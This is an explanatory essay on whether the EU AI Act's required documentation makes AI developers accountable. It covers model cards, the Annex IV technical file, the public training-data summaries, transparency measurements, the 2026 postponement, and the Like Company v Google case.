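# Does the EU AI Act's required documentation make AI developers accountable?

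## From voluntary model cards to documents required by law

AI documentation is a developer's written account of its own AI model or system, covering its purpose, the data behind it, its measured performance and its known limits. For years developers wrote these accounts voluntarily, usually as a model card, a short document whose form and content the developer chooses. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, makes part of this practice a legal duty for companies that put AI on the EU market. It requires a technical file for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, a documentation file for models that can serve many purposes, and a public summary of those models' training data. The developer still writes all three documents about its own product, so requiring them does not by itself settle whether the developer is answerable for what it writes.

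### The purpose of model cards and datasheets

A group of researchers, almost all of whom then worked at Google, introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019. They complained that companies were releasing models for use in medicine, hiring and policing with very little information about how well the models worked, and for whom. People discovered faults only after the models had gone into use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with collaborators that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

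Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release each model with a model card, a record of one or two pages. It had nine sections: basic details, intended use, relevant factors (such as groups of people or types of camera), metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They asked developers to break the results down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a group for which the model works badly. In their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, the "smiling" label was wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. They hoped that buyers would use cards to compare models, and that people affected by a model might use them to seek a remedy.

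In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) made a similar proposal for datasets. In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They wanted the same for every dataset, and wrote questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, and how it is collected, distributed and maintained. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because it was partly meant to make the people who build a dataset think carefully about it.

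Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the accuracy of a card "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubt that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommend using third-party audits and adversarial testing as well. Machine learning adopted the datasheet without the standards or the regulator found in the fields to which Gebru and colleagues compare it. In electronics, they explain, a component's datasheet complements international standards for manufacturing and testing the component. In medicine, a regulator reviews the evidence on a drug before a trial begins.

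Critics call model cards self-reporting, meaning that a developer describes its own product and no outsider has checked the description. The developer decides what goes in. Mitchell and colleagues let developers tailor the sections and accepted that a card might omit training data that was proprietary. Their second sample card, for a program that rates how toxic a comment is, describes its training data as proprietary and only briefly outlines the sources. Nobody is responsible for comparing the finished card with the model, and a developer that leaves a section blank breaks no rule. The hope was that users would prefer well-documented models and that competition would then push other developers to document theirs.

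### Two measurements of the voluntary regime

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) measured how common model cards had become on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the 74,970 model pages on the site as of 1 October 2022, 32,111 had cards. They report this share as 44.2%, although the two counts give 42.8%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

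Developers explained how they had built a model far more often than they explained how well it worked or where it failed, the information Mitchell and colleagues had most wanted. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect the standard sections and found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. These last two sections were more common among the hundred most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation. Only 639 cards covered environmental impact, and in 542 of those the text appeared to come from model-building software that filled in a template.

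The effort of writing model cards does not seem enough to explain the gaps in them. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and needed about 40 minutes for each. Liang and colleagues compared these models with 92 similar ones and found that weekly downloads rose moderately after the cards were added. That reward was evidently too small to make good cards the norm. The study is limited as evidence about today's leading developers because its data are from 2022, most of the pages belonged to small projects, and a keyword search can detect a section but cannot verify that its contents are true.

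The largest developers now write at much greater length. An online index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 28,000 words. Length is a poor guide to coverage, however, and the best measurement of coverage is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have compiled since 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model.)

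*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and covers a specific disclosure, such as the amount of computing power used in training or the outside parties that tested the model for risks. Seven companies prepared their own reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered what the companies had made public, using an AI agent to help search. Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, settled the rest by discussion, and then gave every company a chance to respond.

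The average score in 2025 was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The drop from 58 in 2024 cannot all be attributed to growing secrecy, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several stricter. Other signs of declining transparency do not depend on the scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Because disclosure was voluntary, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, could stop disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2025, after disclosing all three in 2024.

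Companies disclosed the least about training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether someone could replicate it from the description. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, earned none. On the twelve indicators about how companies acquire data, the average was 31%. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data, although the press had reported many licensing deals. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason companies disclose so little. If they are right, a company facing such a suit benefits from withholding the information, which is a more serious problem than the usual complaint that companies lose nothing by omitting it. IBM earned full marks on both groups of indicators, which shows that disclosure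 is possible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have more to gain from disclosure than its rivals do.

Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally leave out essential information about the model itself. The researchers awarded points for disclosure without inspecting the models or the data, so even a score of 100 would rest on the company's own statements.

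### A test for accountability

More disclosure would therefore not settle whether developers are accountable. Settling that requires a definition of accountability strict enough to rule out some arrangements. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, offers a widely applicable one. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

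Bovens was writing about EU institutions, but the parts of his definition apply easily to companies too. Two of his arguments bear on documentation. First, transparency alone is not accountability, because a person can publish information without any particular forum examining it. Second, sanctions must be possible. Some scholars consider reporting and debate sufficient, but Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from merely providing information. For him, consequences include bad publicity as well as fines, and they need not come from the forum itself.

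On that broad reading the voluntary regime had a little accountability in it. A journalist can be a forum, and a low score on a public index can embarrass a company. But no reader of a model card could oblige the developer to write one, to answer a question about it or to correct it. Applied to a document that the law requires, Bovens's definition turns into four questions:

1. Must the document exist in a set form?
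2. Who may read it?
3. Can anyone check it against the system, the model or the data?
4. What follows if it is missing or false?

Model cards are voluntary. Usually anyone can read them, but hardly anyone checks them, and a developer whose card is inadequate risks only embarrassment. A legal duty makes documentation mandatory, but who can read it, who checks it, and what happens if it is inadequate depend on how legislators designed the duty and what the authorities do with it.

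### The three documents in the AI Act

The Act requires documentation from the provider, which is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. What the provider must document depends on whether the product is a high-risk system or a general-purpose AI model. A high-risk system is one used for a purpose that the Act lists as sensitive, or one that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems.

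One product often involves both categories. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model is a downstream provider. It must document the tool as a high-risk system, but it did not train the model and cannot describe it without help. The Act therefore requires model providers to give downstream providers some information, in addition to keeping documentation ready for the authorities.

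| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who supervises it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file (technical documentation) | Provider of a high-risk system | Authorities, on request | Mainly national market surveillance authorities | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for safety parts of regulated products |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model, for which the voluntary Code of Practice offers a Model Documentation Form | Provider of the model | AI Office and national authorities, on request; downstream providers receive part of it | AI Office | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |
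| Public training summary | Provider of the model | Anyone | AI Office | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for older ones |

The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the duties began on 2 August 2025, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models that were already on the market when the duties began. For the first year, the AI Office could not enforce the obligation on providers of new models, so the most important element of accountability on Bovens's definition was missing. Blankvoort and colleagues concluded from earlier research on model cards that the industry's documentation was generally poor, and they saw a risk that the same companies'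 public summaries would be poor too. They also note that most of the documentation the Act requires from model providers is confidential, with the training summary as a public exception.

The documentation requirements for high-risk systems take effect later. An amending regulation gave providers 16 more months to comply for the uses that the Act lists (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026), and the Act as a whole will take full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). As of December 2026, no provider has to produce the Annex IV file, the most detailed of the three documents.

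## The technical file for high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up a technical file before putting the system on the market and keep the file up to date. The file must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and give the authorities enough information to assess this.

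### Contents of the file

The minimum contents are on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, in nine points:

1. A general description of the system, including its purpose, version, hardware and instructions for use.
2. Its parts and development, including design choices, training data, tests and cybersecurity.
3. Its capabilities, limits and foreseeable risks, and the means of monitoring and controlling it.
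4. The reasons why the chosen performance measures suit the system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Changes that the provider makes during the system's life.
7. The technical standards that the provider applied, or what it did instead.
8. A copy of the declaration that the system conforms to the Act.
9. The plan for monitoring performance after sale.

The technical file covers much more than a model card does. For example, a hypothetical firm with 40 employees and yearly sales of €4 million sells employers a program that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. It built the program on another company's language model, which it trained further on 200,000 past job applications.

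| Subject | What the firm must write in its Annex IV file | What a model card usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Where the 200,000 applications came from, what they cover, and how the firm selected, labelled and cleaned them | A short description, or nothing if the data are proprietary |
| Accuracy across groups | Expected overall accuracy, accuracy for specific groups of applicants, measures of possible discrimination, and all test reports | Some test results, which the format's inventors wanted by group |
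| Human oversight | What recruiters need in order to interpret and supervise the rankings, with an assessment of those measures | Intended uses, but no section on oversight |
| Risk management | How the firm identifies and reduces risks, including discrimination | Ethical considerations and caveats |
| Later changes | Changes already made, changes planned in advance, and the monitoring plan | The model's version and date |

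The test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. If the firm reports that its program is equally accurate for men and women, an authority can therefore ask for the test report and question the employee who signed it.

Point 2 requires "datasheets" on the training data and methods, but only "where relevant". Gebru and colleagues borrowed the term from electronics, and the Annex neither defines it nor prescribes the questions they proposed. The Annex does list provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning, which are among the things developers have been least willing to disclose voluntarily.

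The firm needs information and technical access from the provider of the language model it bought, and the Act requires the two companies to agree on these in writing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the AI omnibus, made a breach of that duty punishable by a fine.

Smaller companies may cover the nine points on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for that category. All nine points still apply, so the effect on quality will depend on how much detail the form requires.

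Annex IV sets no performance thresholds. For example, a firm must state how accurate its program is for different groups, but the Annex sets no limit on how much that accuracy may differ between them. Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into ones a firm can test, but they are late.

### Readers of the file and penalties

Under Article 18 of the original Act, which AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces, the provider must keep the file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider does not publish it. An employer that buys the CV program receives instructions for use instead. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the program's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

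Most of the EU database of high-risk systems is open to the public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71* page. Under *Annex VIII*, each entry identifies the provider and briefly describes the system's purpose, inputs and logic. The provider must also attach the instructions for use, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. A rejected applicant could therefore look up the CV program and perhaps learn how well it works for people like them. These instructions are the closest thing in the high-risk rules to a compulsory public model card, although the datasheets, test reports and risk analysis behind them remain confidential.

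Authorities can see far more. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. An authority could rerun the CV firm's tests and compare the results with the signed reports. It can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the documents and data have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

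Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have their own right of access to the documents. The original Act let them request documents directly (see the older text on the European Commission's *Article 77* page). Since the omnibus, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider if necessary and pass them on without undue delay. These bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination has occurred, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system. A test may be needed because even a complete file can leave out the comparison that would reveal discrimination.

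The Act, in *Chapter XII Penalties*, sets the maximum fines:

- **Breach of a provider's duties**, including the duty to have a proper file: €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.
- **Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information** in reply to a request from an authority or an outside assessor: €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for lacking a file and up to €100 million for a false answer. The CV firm's limits would be €120,000 and €40,000. A company that conceals a breach still faces the larger fine if the authority discovers it, which weakens the incentive to lie that the lower maximum for false answers seems to create.

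This duty fully meets Bovens's definition of accountability on paper, but the provider has to answer only if the authority chooses to ask, and it usually asks after the system is on the market.

### The check before sale

Providers check their own files in seven of the Act's eight listed areas, under a procedure called internal control, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. These areas include education, employment, credit and other essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

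*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, examines its technical file to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can sell the system. For the CV program, the people who wrote the file and the people who approve it could be colleagues in a company of 40.

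The eighth area is biometrics, such as recognising people's faces or emotions. Here a provider may choose internal control if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, has access to the data sets, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory.

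AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the product's own assessment procedure, which often involves an outside assessor. The omnibus confirms that a product containing high-risk AI does not need an outside assessor for that reason alone. Where product law lets manufacturers assess their own products against official standards, they may still do so, provided they also apply standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements for the AI. The omnibus also removed machinery from this regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

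A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. If the CV firm's file describes how the program will keep learning from employers' decisions, that learning needs no new assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as the authorities will accept.

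### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A provider can avoid the file by concluding that its system, although used in a listed area, poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for this conclusion: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for a later assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work.

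The CV program evaluates applicants, so it would almost certainly count as profiling. A program that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify for the exception. A tool that summarises each CV for a recruiter, for example, falls between the two. Its provider could call this preparation, but a critic could argue that the summary determines which applicants the recruiter notices.

The Commission had to issue guidelines on these borderline cases by 2 February 2026, but it did not open a consultation on a draft until 19 May, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. Another law firm, Gowling WLG, reads the draft as treating the exception narrowly and preventing companies from escaping the rules by splitting a system into modules.

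A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasoning before sale, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration. Parliament and the member states kept it, and the final omnibus describes it as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the legislators shortened the entry, so the provider must still name the ground on which it relies but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it offers the system.

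The reasons were the part of the entry that an outsider could have disputed. A journalist can now learn that a company regards its hiring tool as performing a "narrow procedural task", but not why. An authority can still demand the full reasoning, and under Article 80 it can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### The dispute over internal control

Legal scholars objected to internal control soon after the Commission proposed it. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that nearly all providers would assess themselves, using standards from private bodies in which civil society has little influence. Even biometric systems could escape outside assessment once standards existed. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), Sandra Wachter criticised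 the final law for its weak oversight and reliance on self-certification.

Civil society groups focused on which systems count as high-risk. In 2023 European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, and more than a hundred other groups asked legislators to remove the exception that became Article 6(3). They argued that it would let companies decide whether the rules applied to them, even though those companies had an interest in avoiding the rules. Legislators kept the exception, but companies cannot use it for systems that profile people, and those that use it must document their assessment and register the system.

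In the Act's recitals, the legislators defend internal control on practical grounds. They reason that professional certifiers know product safety, but hiring and credit software pose different kinds of risk, so the Act limits outside assessment for an initial phase. It lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough competent assessors. Industry adds that outside assessment takes time and money that small firms can't easily spare, and that EU law has long let manufacturers of many ordinary products assess their own goods.

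The precedent is weaker than it looks because a manufacturer assessing its own electric kettle can normally test it against a published standard, and the CV firm has none. The Act calls for an outside assessor when standards are missing for biometric systems. But providers of hiring software assess themselves whether or not standards exist, so the firm would both interpret a general requirement and decide whether it had met it.

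Industry fairly replies that an outside assessor would have no standard either, and judging whether a program is accurate enough requires one. The provider would also choose and pay the assessor, and assessors are scarce. The omnibus temporarily lets bodies already approved under product law assess AI in products covered by that law, and gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the Act. But an assessor could check without a standard whether the signed test report matches the test results, or whether the datasheet matches the data. For most listed uses, nobody outside the company has to check either before sale.

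### The postponement

The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gives two main reasons for the delay in the recitals: standards and guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. Member states were due to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but almost a year later the legislators still cited delays in establishing them. The recitals do not include a count of the late states. Some authorities were already at work. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guide to the technical file with worked examples. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had also asked for a two-year pause.

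EDRi and many other civil society groups opposed the wider package of digital reforms that included the omnibus, which they saw as a rollback of rights. William Fry found it ironic that, in the week the deadlines were postponed, the Commission produced the detailed guidance industry had requested. The legislators' reasons are still hard to dismiss, because a file that no authority is ready to read would do little for accountability. But the delay also rewards the governments and standards bodies that caused it, and the people these systems assess are worse off for it.

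The sixteen-month delay also increases the number of systems that may never need an Annex IV file. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that one unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. If the CV firm makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged program for years without an Annex IV file. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers' systems have no such deadline. How many systems remain exempt will depend on how strictly authorities interpret "significant" for software that its developers update constantly.

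There is no record yet of how well providers comply with the duty to write an Annex IV file. Liang and colleagues measured how complete and truthful model cards are, but nobody can do the same for these files yet, and confidentiality will make such a study difficult even after December 2027. The earliest evidence will probably come from enforcement. Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year. Under the omnibus, the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and it must publish its decisions on non-compliance.

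## The public summary of training data

Providers show the Annex IV file only to authorities, but anyone can read the summary of training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, including an open-source model, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The provider must fill in the AI Office's template, which the European Commission published with instructions in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

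According to Recital 107 in the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise and enforce their rights. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and it should respect trade secrets. The Commission also expects other readers, such as people whose personal data a provider may have used, companies that build on the model, and researchers.

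### What the template requires

The template has three sections and covers every stage of training, from the initial training on large amounts of data to the final adjustments. The first section identifies the provider and the model, and gives the data's languages, types of content, latest collection date and approximate size. Providers report size by choosing one of three bands for each type of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. One model in the middle band can therefore have up to 10,000 times as much training text as another.

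The second section covers the sources of the data, and the level of detail depends on the source:

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name of each large dataset, with a link if there is one; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has licences, and for what type of content | Names of the licensors and datasets |
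| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Names that are not publicly known |
| Websites it scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), collection period, kinds of site, and the top domains | Other domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or data from its other services, and which services | Amount of data |
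| Synthetic data (output of AI models) | Names of the general-purpose models that produced it, if they are on the market; information about any others | Amount of data |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. A provider that combined a hundred datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, although it is not allowed to split one dataset to stay under the threshold.

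A provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each scraped a million domains, a large provider would have to name 100,000 and a small one only 1,000. A regional newspaper could easily be missing from either list. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but providers may refuse.

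In the third section, providers must describe how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, and how they respected copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

The template does not require providers to list individual works or state the proportions in which they mixed their sources. It also excludes material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

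The AI Office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, demand corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. But the Commission says the AI Office will not go through a model's training data work by work or check whether a provider used specific content. The office can easily object to a blank field, but a website left off an otherwise plausible list will probably come to light only through a lawsuit, a leak or a whistleblower.

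### The first summaries

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish open-source project SpeakLeash, and Bria AI, which makes image models. They also found a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not claim to be the required summary. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. When the news outlet Euractiv asked about the missing summaries that month, Google and OpenAI replied that they were working to understand the requirements. Mistral did not reply.

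To grade the documents, Blankvoort and colleagues wrote 242 questions, each about one piece of information or one aspect of the document. They scored each answer 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient or missing. The researchers gave more weight to questions they considered important, such as those about specific data sources, and skipped questions that did not apply to a model. They then calculated an overall transparency score from clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and an overall usefulness score from how easily readers could obtain the document and how well they could understand it.

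The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models was the best, scoring 92.90% for transparency and 97.14% for usefulness. It followed the template closely and marked the fields that did not apply. Microsoft's Phi-4 document scored 33.30% for transparency and 24.54% for usefulness. It had no section on user data, and it answered a question about the use of public data by stating that Microsoft obeys the law on personal information. However, Phi-4 is an older model, so its summary is not due until August 2027.

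The scores measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria scored 86.97% for transparency although it disclosed little, because it reported training only on licensed data and the template has few questions about such data. A low score does not prove a breach of the law, since the researchers counted optional fields as compulsory. They also had no access to the training data, so even their "correctness" score could not show whether a summary was true.

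One researcher scored each document, and a second then reviewed the scores with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between people who score separately, as the scorers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index did. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, funded the study and employs one of the three researchers. It had earlier proposed a more detailed template, so it already had a position in the debate. The researchers published their questions and scores, so others can challenge their judgements.

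### Summaries since enforcement began

The two Dublin researchers continued the count at their AI Accountability Lab. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports 39 summaries, of which the lab had graded 38. The lab judged that about 20 more were missing, not counting older models. The average grades were mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness.

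The lab gives examples of what was wrong:

- **Domains:** No provider named the specific websites it had crawled, although the template asks for a list.
- **Common Crawl:** Most providers said they had used this public archive of web pages but did not say which version. The archive changes over time, so readers could not look up which pages it contained.
- **Vague wording:** Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.
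- **Shared summaries:** Google published one document for a whole family of models. The Commission allows this only if the separate summaries would be identical, and the lab believed that the models had been trained in significantly different ways.

The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. The Commission wants providers to post each summary visibly on their website and wherever they distribute the model, but OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act. A publisher unaware of the requirement would be unlikely to look there.

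By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had a D+ for usefulness. Google's two had a C. The 13 summaries with at least a B+ for transparency came from smaller companies, open projects and public bodies, including the Polish digital ministry.

The rise from four summaries to 80 does not by itself show that the enforcement date worked. Every new model needs a summary, and Maynard argues in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that publishing one mainly shows that a company has recently released a model. The search also changed, and the lab found some of the pages from Google, Anthropic and Mistral by accident, so it may have missed others in January.

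Late in 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* cited the description of training data in Gemini 3 Pro's model card as an example of a major provider failing to meet the template. The tracker now lists a summary for the model. A new release cannot account for a summary that appears months after the model, so the prospect of fines probably helped. Summaries from Chinese developers also suggest this. In August, the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, but by December it had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that, between those months, the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary.

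Coverage has hardly improved, however. In August the lab had found about two-thirds of the summaries it was looking for. In December it had found 80 and listed 46 models without one, which puts coverage at 63%. Part of the reason may be that the lab planned to count closely related models separately. But the 80 include some summaries for old Microsoft models that are not due yet, which inflates the figure. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 missing summaries and IBM for four. The lab has found no summary from IBM, although IBM earned full marks for its data disclosures on the voluntary Foundation Model Transparency Index.

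The first summaries came mostly from small developers that had chosen openness, while the later ones came from large companies that had waited until enforcement was close. The lower grades since January therefore do not show that providers are getting worse. Enforcement seems to have led the large companies to publish summaries, though so far they have disclosed little in them.

### The dispute over detail

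Open Future, a European think tank that worked with Mozilla on the more detailed proposal, predicted this problem. Its paper *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* warned that companies have every incentive to disclose as little as possible, partly because disclosure can draw scrutiny to the most open companies. When the template appeared, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomed its data categories and coverage of every training stage, but criticized the AI Office for replacing exact sizes with broad ranges.

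The Commission answers that it had to balance openness against trade secrets, and that the Act requires only a "summary". These are good reasons not to demand a list of every book and article, but they are less convincing for private data. Recital 107 suggests listing the main collections used in training, "such as large private or public databases", yet the template lets providers withhold the names of licensed datasets and of any private dataset that is not already publicly known. The Commission reasons that rightsholders who license their data already know about the deal. That protects the parties to the deal, but does not help a journalist whose publisher sold the archive, or a researcher studying what the model learned from.

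Rightsholders want more detail because they cannot enforce their rights without knowing that someone has used their work. The law firm Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* describes the template as a battleground between rightsholders and developers. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises rightsholders a list of the most important scraped domains and enough information to assess whether a provider respected the conditions for text and data mining. The lab's evidence from August indicates that rightsholders had not received the list.

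Providers have three objections. The first is trade secrecy. xAI challenged a similar California law in court, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing. The objection has some merit, since a competitor could learn from a developer's choice of data. But the EU template already omits the proportions of the data mix, which are probably more valuable to a competitor than the name of a well-known website.

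A list of scraped sites could help copyright holders sue developers. The think tank Bruegel considers transparency about the origins of datasets problematic because copyright obligations reduce the supply of training data and raise its price. These concerns are an argument for changing copyright law, but a poor argument for a vague summary, because according to Recital 107 the summary exists to help people enforce their rights.

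Providers can more fairly complain that the rules were unclear. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about what the domain list should cover, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported in January 2026 that the Commission was still assessing whether newer models had to comply immediately. Blankvoort and colleagues also struggled to work out the ideal answer for each field. Even so, small developers filled in the template, and Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argued that well-funded laboratories should be able to do the same. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a small open project often has simpler data and less to fear from a lawsuit. But confusion about which domains to list does not explain why a provider would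 omit the whole list or the name of its own crawler.

Orr doubts that more detail would be enough. A list of datasets shows what a developer included, but not why, or how anyone could contest the decision. Web crawlers, for example, collect some pages before others, and research that Orr cites suggests that this ordering can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make improvised decisions look like an orderly plan. Orr's argument is strongest for bias, where the reasons behind a selection matter. Those reasons are of little use to a copyright holder who doesn't yet know whether the developer copied the work.

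### Like Company v Google

A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how this lack of information can affect a publisher. The publisher Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news and information sites, sued Google in Budapest. It alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles, and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced the articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

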